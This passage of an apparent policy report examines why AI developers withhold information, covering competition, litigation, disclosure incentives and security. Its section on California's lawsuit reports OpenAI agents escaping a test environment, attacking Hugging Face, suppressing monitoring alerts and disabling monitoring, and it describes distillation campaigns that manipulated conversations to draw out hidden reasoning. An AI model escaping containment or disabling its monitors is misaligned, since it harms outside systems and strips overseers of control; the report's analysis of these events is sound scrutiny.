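When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model instead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) listed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" among the reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping others from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. He objected that he could no longer see how the model had handled a complicated prompt.

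OpenAI's safety reason for hiding raw reasoning is a serious one, but it explains hiding the text from ordinary users better than hiding it from researchers. The company hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and unfiltered reasoning might not be fit to show to customers. In 2026 METR got access to raw chains of thought from four developers, which suggests that companies can protect the text from rivals without keeping it from every outsider.

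Hiding the reasoning also gives only partial protection. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a similar operation that began in July and targeted OpenAI's own models. The operators manipulated conversations to draw out reasoning that OpenAI had meant to keep hidden, without breaking into any database.

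The companies have a stake in the matter, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China. The US government has since made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Large-scale distillation still seems very likely to have taken place, because so many accounts agree on it.

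Defending against distillation may make outside scrutiny harder. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts focused on a few capabilities, and an independent safety test can look much the same. The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. If a company did this to a researcher by mistake, the researcher would publish results based on responses that customers don't get, and might never find out. Researchers can avoid this by registering with the developer, but then the developer knows who is testing its model.

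### Meta closes its best models

Meta kept Muse Spark closed but returned to open weights in August 2026 with Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay the same day arguing that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

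Meta has since applied this principle selectively. In early September it would not say whether it would release the weights of its newer Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On October 15 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. The Chinese news service Jiemian reports that Meta described this model as weaker than Muse Wonder, which it had introduced earlier that week and kept closed (界面新闻, *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源*, 2026).

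Proprietary cost explains this pattern better than Zuckerberg's essay does. If Meta's main aim were to distribute the most powerful AI widely, it would have released Muse Wonder. Meta loses relatively little by giving away a second-best model, since customers who want the best must still come to Meta or one of its rivals. It also gains commercially. The market analyst Neil Shah, quoted by 鲍 in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, said that most of Meta's American competitors sell closed models and that Meta could fill the gap for developers who want open ones. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wanted lower barriers for American open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

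### Companies that disclose anyway

IBM's score of 95 on the 2025 Index is fairly easy to reconcile with the theory. Its Granite model was cheap to train and was not among the most capable, so rivals at the frontier had little to learn from it. IBM also sells mainly to large businesses, whose lawyers and auditors are likely to ask where a model's training data came from, so disclosure probably helps it win customers.

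The Chinese developers are harder to explain. DeepSeek releases the weights of its strongest models even though it has capable competitors both at home and in the United States. It may have more to gain from openness because it is behind. The leading American companies won't learn much from a model weaker than their own, while free weights attract users who would otherwise have little reason to switch. If the US agencies are right about distillation, DeepSeek also paid less for some of the capabilities it is giving away. That might help explain why it discloses so little about its data, since a full account would require it to admit the distillation.

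This explanation is plausible but a little too convenient, because anyone can defend the theory by finding a hidden benefit whenever a company discloses something valuable. A fairer test would be whether a company that releases its best model openly starts to hold back after taking the lead, as it should if competition is what matters. Meta's behaviour fits only loosely, because it closed its best models while still trying to catch up. If a Chinese developer overtook the American companies and continued to release the weights of its best models, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

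Competition is also a poor explanation for some of the lowest scores on the Index, such as those of Mistral and Midjourney. Neither company makes the most capable general-purpose models. Both may have methods worth protecting, but the Index also covers matters such as how a company enforces its rules on users, and competitors could gain little from that information. Competition also can't explain why a company would choose not to test its model for a particular danger, because rivals can't exploit a result that the company keeps to itself.

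## Liability: when a disclosure becomes evidence

Information that rivals can't use may still help someone who wants to sue. Authors can check a list of training sources to see whether a company copied their books, and a plaintiff can use a worrying test result to argue that the company knew about a danger. Liability may therefore explain why companies withhold some information that wouldn't help rivals, or choose not to run a test at all.

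### From a training table to a courtroom

Meta's February 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model listed seven sources of training data and their weights. Books made up 4.5% of the mix. The researchers wrote that some of the books came from Books3, part of a public dataset called the Pile. The Pile's creators had explained in a 2020 paper that Books3 was a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a file-sharing site that hosted pirated books.

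In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and a third author sued Meta for copyright infringement, relying on those two papers. Plaintiffs in American federal courts must allege plausible facts before discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, and the LLaMA paper supplied those facts. Meta asked the judge to dismiss most of the claims, but not the claim that it had copied the books to train its model.

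Discovery then revealed far more than the paper had. Messages unsealed in early 2025 showed that Meta employees had also downloaded books from LibGen, a much larger pirate library. Even so, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training on the books was fair use, because the authors suing Meta had offered no meaningful evidence that it hurt their sales. He stressed that other authors might win with better evidence.

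Anthropic researchers wrote in a 2021 paper that "internet books" made up 32% of a language dataset, and that most of the smaller sources came from the Pile. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024, citing that paper and the company's more recent acknowledgment that it had used the Pile. Through discovery they learned that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million books from LibGen and two million from another pirate library. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

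The settlement covered about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful, so a defeat at trial could have cost Anthropic between about $360 million and $72 billion.

Alsup had limited the class action to the two libraries that the writers learned about in discovery, leaving out Books3, which outsiders already knew about. So Anthropic paid because of facts it had never published, but its publications had helped the writers reach discovery, where they found those facts. A cautious lawyer could conclude that even a minor disclosure is dangerous if it helps a plaintiff get that far.

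### Did lawsuits make developers hide their data?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 paper identifies two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2" |
| November 2022 | Programmers sue GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant |
| January 2023 | Artists sue the image generation company Stability AI |
| February 2023 | Meta names Books3 in the LLaMA paper |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds the construction of GPT-4's dataset |
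| June and July 2023 | Authors sue OpenAI and Meta |
| July 2023 | Meta describes Llama 2's data as a new mix from "publicly available sources" |

These dates suggest that developers didn't go quiet simply because authors sued them. OpenAI had been vague about the books it trained on for three years before any author sued it. The Llama 2 paper came out only 11 days after Kadrey's suit, and Meta had probably written most of it by then.

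Companies can also fear a lawsuit long before one is filed. In a 2021 online chat that authors suing Meta later used as evidence, Meta researcher Tim Dettmers wrote that the company couldn't use the Pile in its current form for legal reasons. Meta still named Books3 two years later, so legal concerns had not yet stopped it from disclosing the dataset.

One of the unsealed emails is much better evidence than the timing. In it, a Meta product manager listed ways to limit the risk of training on LibGen, including removing files clearly marked as pirated and not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen at all. At least one frontier developer therefore planned to conceal a data source partly to reduce its legal exposure.

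Liability is probably not the main reason the industry is so secretive. On the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored slightly worse on compute than on how they acquired their data, even though no author can sue over the number of chips a company used. Competition would probably keep most of the training recipe secret even if copyright law disappeared. Liability matters more when companies withhold the names of particular data sources, which would help a plaintiff much more than a rival.

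Withholding details of training data also protects developers less than it seems to. Authors who sued OpenAI in 2023 used figures in the GPT-3 paper to estimate that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many. The New York Times, which sued that December, attached examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word, evidence it got from the model without a list of the training data.

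### California's complaint against OpenAI

Safety disclosures can end up in court in much the same way. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

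Bonta uses OpenAI's own words in two ways. He argues that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could act deceptively and destructively, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

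*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's own recent publications. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Safety researchers would want a developer to publish both findings, but Bonta uses them to support the claim that OpenAI was building systems it couldn't control.

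The complaint also shows how little a company may hand over when the state investigates. Bonta had already opened a formal investigation when he served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties that described selected incidents in general terms. If so, OpenAI had already shared most of this material outside the company in some form. A firm worried about liability would choose such material because it gives an opponent few new facts.

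OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) puts the number of incidents the company had disclosed publicly at 27. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Still, an investigator with legal powers apparently learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had.

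OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That last point has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from evaluators such as METR that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. But a weakness shared by all the companies could still be a public nuisance.

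The case has barely begun. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). California gives defendants 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", and he still has to prove them.

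The lawsuit seems to be ambiguous evidence that candour gets punished, because OpenAI published both of the findings Bonta cites after he had served the subpoena. It knew that a state was investigating and disclosed unflattering results anyway. It may have judged that the findings would come out in discovery, so publishing them early would do little extra harm and would let OpenAI describe them in its own terms. The worry is that the lawsuit could discourage disclosure by a company that has had no public incident and could keep a similar finding to itself.

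Other plaintiffs also rely on what companies publish. In its June lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief. One of those statements was OpenAI's April 2025 admission that its GPT-4o model had become too agreeable, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

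In November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying largely on the companies' own warnings. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and cites a passage in Anthropic's stock market filing about a catastrophe too large for the insurance industry to cover. Anthropic had good reason to include that warning, since investors can sue a company over risks it leaves out, but including it also gave other plaintiffs evidence to use against the company.

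### The incentive not to look

A company that doesn't run a test has no result to publish or hand over. Not knowing about a hazard can also protect it in court, because in some cases the plaintiff has to prove what the company knew. When California local governments sued paint makers over lead in houses, a state appeals court held in 2017 that the governments had to show the companies actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. The governments proved this with decades-old documents, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

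Dye's 1985 model of managers who may have nothing to disclose can show how much firms gain when outsiders don't know whether they have tested their products. Suppose product safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all firms have tested their products, and buyers can't tell which half. Buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. A firm that has tested its product will publish the result only if it is higher than T, the price buyers pay when a firm publishes nothing.

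The silent firms are a mixture. Half of all firms have not tested, and their products average 0.5. The others have tested and found a result below T, and theirs average T/2. The price for silence has to equal the average for the whole group:

T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × T × T/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × T)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Firms with results below 0.41 stay silent. If a share p of firms have tested, rather than half, the threshold is (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p.

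| Share of firms that have tested | Firms hide results below | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Buyers can infer little from a firm's silence when testing is rare. But when nearly all firms test, a silent firm is probably hiding something, so buyers pay it less. Anything that makes testing more common therefore also makes firms disclose more, even if no law requires them to publish.

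The model leaves out lawsuits, which could raise or lower the threshold. More firms will hide bad results if publishing them leads to lawsuits, and fewer will if courts are likely to uncover the results later and punish firms for hiding them.

Requiring firms to disclose what they know about their risks may leave the public knowing less, because firms decide how much to learn. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell make this argument in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Under voluntary disclosure, a firm can test, publish good results and withhold bad ones, which makes testing attractive. A duty to disclose removes that option, so firms test less. Polinsky and Shavell agree that, for any given amount of knowledge, consumers do better when firms have to share it.

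In Dye's model, when half the firms have tested and disclosure is voluntary, a firm that doesn't test gets 0.414. A firm that tests can expect 0.586 on average, because it gets the full value of a good result and can withhold a bad one and still get 0.414. A test is therefore worth up to about 0.17. If the law forces every firm that has tested to publish, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested and pay it 0.5. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average, since good and bad results balance out, so even a very cheap test isn't worth buying.

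Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem under negligence, where a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, but not under strict liability, where it pays for any harm its product causes. Consumers who know they will be fully compensated have no reason to pay less for a riskier product, so the firm gains nothing by concealing the risk. This is a good argument for strict liability, but it assumes that firms can pay. No AI company could compensate everyone harmed by the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic described to investors.

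American chemicals law comes close to the arrangement that Polinsky and Shavell warned about. Since 1976, companies have had to report information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk, but for decades the law seldom made them look for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2005 that regulators had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when reviews began. Testing is also expensive, so the law doesn't fully explain why companies didn't find out more.

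A duty to test removes the reward for ignorance. If every firm has to test, p in Dye's model rises to 1 and the threshold falls to 0. A duty to disclose then does no harm, because the firm can't avoid the knowledge. But a firm can comply by running a poor test. An AI developer could ask a model about dangerous chemistry in a few clumsy ways, record that it gave no useful answer, and truthfully publish the result. A useful duty would have to specify how hard the developer must try to bring out the dangerous behaviour, or let someone else run the test.

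AI developers also have reasons for testing that are not included in the model. They want to know what their products can do, and they can fix a dangerous flaw if they find it before release. There is little public evidence that any of them has skipped a safety test because lawyers advised against it, but this is hard to study because outsiders can't tell whether a company decided against a test or never thought of it.

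### Why silence is risky too

Courts have long treated a company's choice not to look for risks as a poor defence in some cases. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. California's supreme court ruled in 1991 that a manufacturer can be strictly liable for failing to warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best science of the time. An AI company that avoids a standard test may therefore still be liable, although courts haven't settled how far these product rules apply to AI models. The rules also fit the July attack poorly, because Hugging Face needed OpenAI to contain its agents more than it needed a warning.

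A company that discloses only part of the truth can face larger penalties than one that says nothing. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, partly under the law that Bonta is using against OpenAI. The company had marketed pelvic mesh implants without disclosing serious complications that it knew about. The penalties were so large because the courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI's two entities would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company of that size. If a court instead counted every misleading assurance to a customer, the total could reach billions.

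These rules push companies to be accurate, but a company can also avoid misleading anyone by saying less or being vaguer. If a safety framework promises continuous monitoring, a plaintiff can check that promise against the facts. A promise of "appropriate" monitoring is much harder to check, and it tells researchers less about what the company does. Liability for broken promises may therefore lead developers to keep more of their promises but also to make weaker ones.

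### Safe harbours and legal privilege

A safe harbour protects a company from some penalty if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting a problem promptly. The Environmental Protection Agency tried one for the chemicals law in the early 1990s. It offered fixed penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to companies that handed over risk studies they should already have reported. Companies turned in more than 10,000 studies. The offer worked because the studies already existed and companies that withheld theirs faced much larger fines.

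The agency also runs a broader programme that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to come forward if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported, and if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Leniency gives a company little reason to report violations if it doesn't expect to be caught.

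An AI safe harbour could copy a rule that American courts already apply to repairs. If someone falls on a broken stair and the owner then fixes it, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove negligence. Lawmakers could likewise stop plaintiffs from using a promptly published safety finding to prove the developer was at fault, but let them prove the same facts by other means. Under such a rule, Bonta would have had to do without the October report on disabled monitoring, or get the underlying records through his subpoena. But a company could publish its worst secrets mainly to keep them out of court, so the protection should cover only the act of publishing, not the harm itself or a misleading account of it.

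Researchers need protection as well. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. This would let outsiders produce findings that a company's lawyers can't hold back, though it would not make the company itself publish anything.

Unlike a safe harbour, legal privilege protects information only while the company keeps it confidential. A company can have its lawyers commission an investigation and then refuse to hand over what the investigators told them. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a court can reject a company's claim to it. After a 2019 data breach at the American bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

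Experience in cybersecurity suggests that legal privilege hinders investigations, though its supporters argue that people investigate more honestly when their words can't be used against them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with breaches. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who could see the findings, so companies learned less from being hacked. An AI developer that handled a loss of control in this way would keep the details from the public and from many of its own engineers. A conditional safe harbour backed by a credible threat of enforcement looks like the better remedy, because it rewards the company for reporting the incident.

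## Security: withholding what could be stolen or misused

A developer may also keep something secret because a criminal or a hostile state could use it. Companies and officials call this security whether a company is hiding details that would help someone steal its model, withholding a finding that would help attackers break into other people's systems, or keeping a model from the public because of what users might do with it. OpenAI mentioned safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4, but did not say which of these dangers it meant.

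| Purpose | What the company withholds | From whom | What would show that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent theft | Where it keeps model weights and who can copy them | Spies, criminals, dishonest staff | Thieves tried and failed because they lacked the details |
| Prevent attacks | Flaws in software or cryptography, and how it found them | Anyone who could exploit a flaw before defenders fix it | Defenders fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it |
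| Prevent misuse | The model, or its most dangerous abilities | The public, or everyone outside the company | Less misuse than after a comparable open release, or defenders who used the delay to prepare |

### Details that would help a thief

Whoever steals a model's weights gets the result of all its training and can remove its safeguards. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). A developer therefore has good reason to hide the layout of its network and the names of staff who can copy the weights.

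A developer gives away much less by describing its defences in general terms. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key, and security engineers have largely followed him. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published a list of 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five levels of protection against them. Most of the companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index described their protections, and there is no public evidence that this made theft easier, though companies seldom report thefts.

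In the best-known case of theft, US prosecutors in 2024 charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure. Ding had access to the files as an employee, so the theft didn't depend on anything a company had published.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first prominent language model that a developer held back as too dangerous. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

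OpenAI used the delay to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for text from the version released in May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

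That could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation is favoured by OpenAI's report in the GPT-3 paper, six months after anyone could download the full model, that it still knew of no successful use by malicious actors. The delay also didn't fully restrict access. In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing.

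OpenAI was right that people would misuse more capable language models. In May 2024 it reported that five covert influence operations had used its later models, although it didn't think the models had helped them reach many more people. So GPT-2's staged release was useful mainly as practice for later releases.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

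Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview but still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A developer can evidently restrict access to a model and still disclose its risks. Willison (2026), writing from outside the company, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

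It is harder to say how much the head start achieved. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage at finding them was unclear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That left little time for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed.

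Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and a few important fixes can matter more than thousands of minor ones. The best evidence would come from comparing later attacks on software the partners had scanned with attacks on similar software they hadn't. No such comparison appears to be public.

Selective access has since become routine. Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals in October. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while at first limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Selective access works better when the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them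 online.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some staff at AI companies want to keep the strongest models from the public permanently. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how widely staff share these views.

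Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from misbehaving on its own. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

Withholding a model also removes much of the usual outside scrutiny. Customers can't find faults in a model they can't use, and developers normally publish a system card only when they release a model. The public could therefore know least about the most dangerous models. The company can still use such a model for its own research, which gives it a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold it. To show that withholding had helped, a developer would need to report how the model behaved in internal use, or let an outside evaluator do so.

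### How software flaws get a deadline

People who find flaws in software have long had to decide whom to tell and when. Their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately reports the flaw to whoever can fix it, normally the software's maker, and sets a date for publishing the details.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits 30 days after the release so that users can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team generally publishes anyway. Since 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. Users can then learn that a problem exists before the team publishes details that could help attackers exploit it.

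Deadlines help because software makers are slow to fix flaws that nobody else knows about. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that publishing a flaw made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

Keeping a flaw secret for a long time is also risky because someone else may find it. In 2017 studies, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated the annual chance of this at 5.7%, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated it at 15 to 20%. If the annual chance r stays constant, the probability that someone else has found the flaw after t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

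| How long the flaw stays secret | Chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Chance at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1% | 5% |
| 1 year | 6% | 20% |
| 3 years | 16% | 49% |
| 5 years | 25% | 67% |

Both studies predate AI models that can find flaws by themselves, so the true rates are probably higher now.

Anthropic largely followed this practice in Project Glasswing. It reported flaws to maintainers and promised to publish the details once they had a fix. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from its detailed report. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the report from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written the report when it published the hash.

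### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the operators of classified systems to move to newer cryptography faster, and referred to discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government. They did not name the algorithms, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

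There is a good case for withholding the methods. Replacing cryptography takes years, but attackers could read a published method in an afternoon. Even these two companies didn't expect to finish replacing their own cryptography until the first half of 2027. The newer standards don't share the weaknesses, so an organisation can protect itself by following the advice without understanding the flaw. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

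But defenders need to know which systems to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, the government's civilian standards agency, named no algorithms, while experts who knew more had to keep quiet. He worries that panic will lead organisations to rush the change, which would cost more than a planned one and could knock out important systems. Some companies knew more than others. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that the company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

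The public warnings were confusing. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that on the day the NSA called for immediate action, it and two other government bodies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation.

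Some of that speculation came from experts, who tried to infer the affected algorithms from the NSA's own advice. Attackers can do the same. In a similar case in 2008, software makers jointly fixed a flaw that Dan Kaminsky had found in the internet's address system, and he asked other experts not to speculate about it for a month. One of them guessed the details in under two weeks, but by then users could at least install the fix.

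Naming the affected standards while withholding the methods would probably have been better. The names would have given attackers real help in deciding where to point their own AI models, but capable attackers were already likely to examine the most widely used algorithms. Without the names, ordinary defenders had only rumours to go on.

Anthropic was able to be more open about other cryptographic research it published in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that nobody had yet deployed. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Outsiders can easily check a complete attack of this kind by running the code, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), but almost nobody can check the December findings.

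The December case also lacks a public deadline, and its recipient, the NSA, may want to use a flaw that a software maker would generally want fixed. The agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tool. Attackers used the leaked tool in WannaCry, which hit more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix. In the December case, the NSA did warn people to move.

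Security concerns may also have stopped some research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Soghoian objected that foreign companies would continue the work anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." On December 8, the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", The Straits Times reported.

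Pausing research is harder to justify than withholding its results. If a foreign laboratory finds a weakness that American companies have stopped looking for, nobody will be able to warn the defenders.

### Telling security from pretext

A fair test of any secret is whether it would let an attacker do something they couldn't do already. The methods behind the December findings easily meet that test, but the discovery dates may not. The dates might tell a foreign government a little about how quickly AI can find such weaknesses, but they would mainly help outsiders check the companies' assurance that they "promptly reported" the findings. VandeHei writes that private talks with the administration had been under way since the summer. The companies' statement included no hashes of their dated reports to the government. Publishing hashes, as Anthropic did with software flaws, would have let outsiders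 check the dates later.

Secrecy had even less security value when OpenAI withheld news of a break-in. In early 2023, a hacker entered the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the FBI or the public, who learned of the break-in when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI's stated reason was that the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners. Once the company had secured the system, a short public notice would have given thieves almost nothing, and it would have helped everyone else judge how well OpenAI protected its work.

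By the same test, the security case for withholding the names of GPT-4's data sources is weak. Knowing which book collection a model was trained on doesn't help anyone attack a power station, although it may help an author sue or a rival catch up.

### The government's secret testing framework

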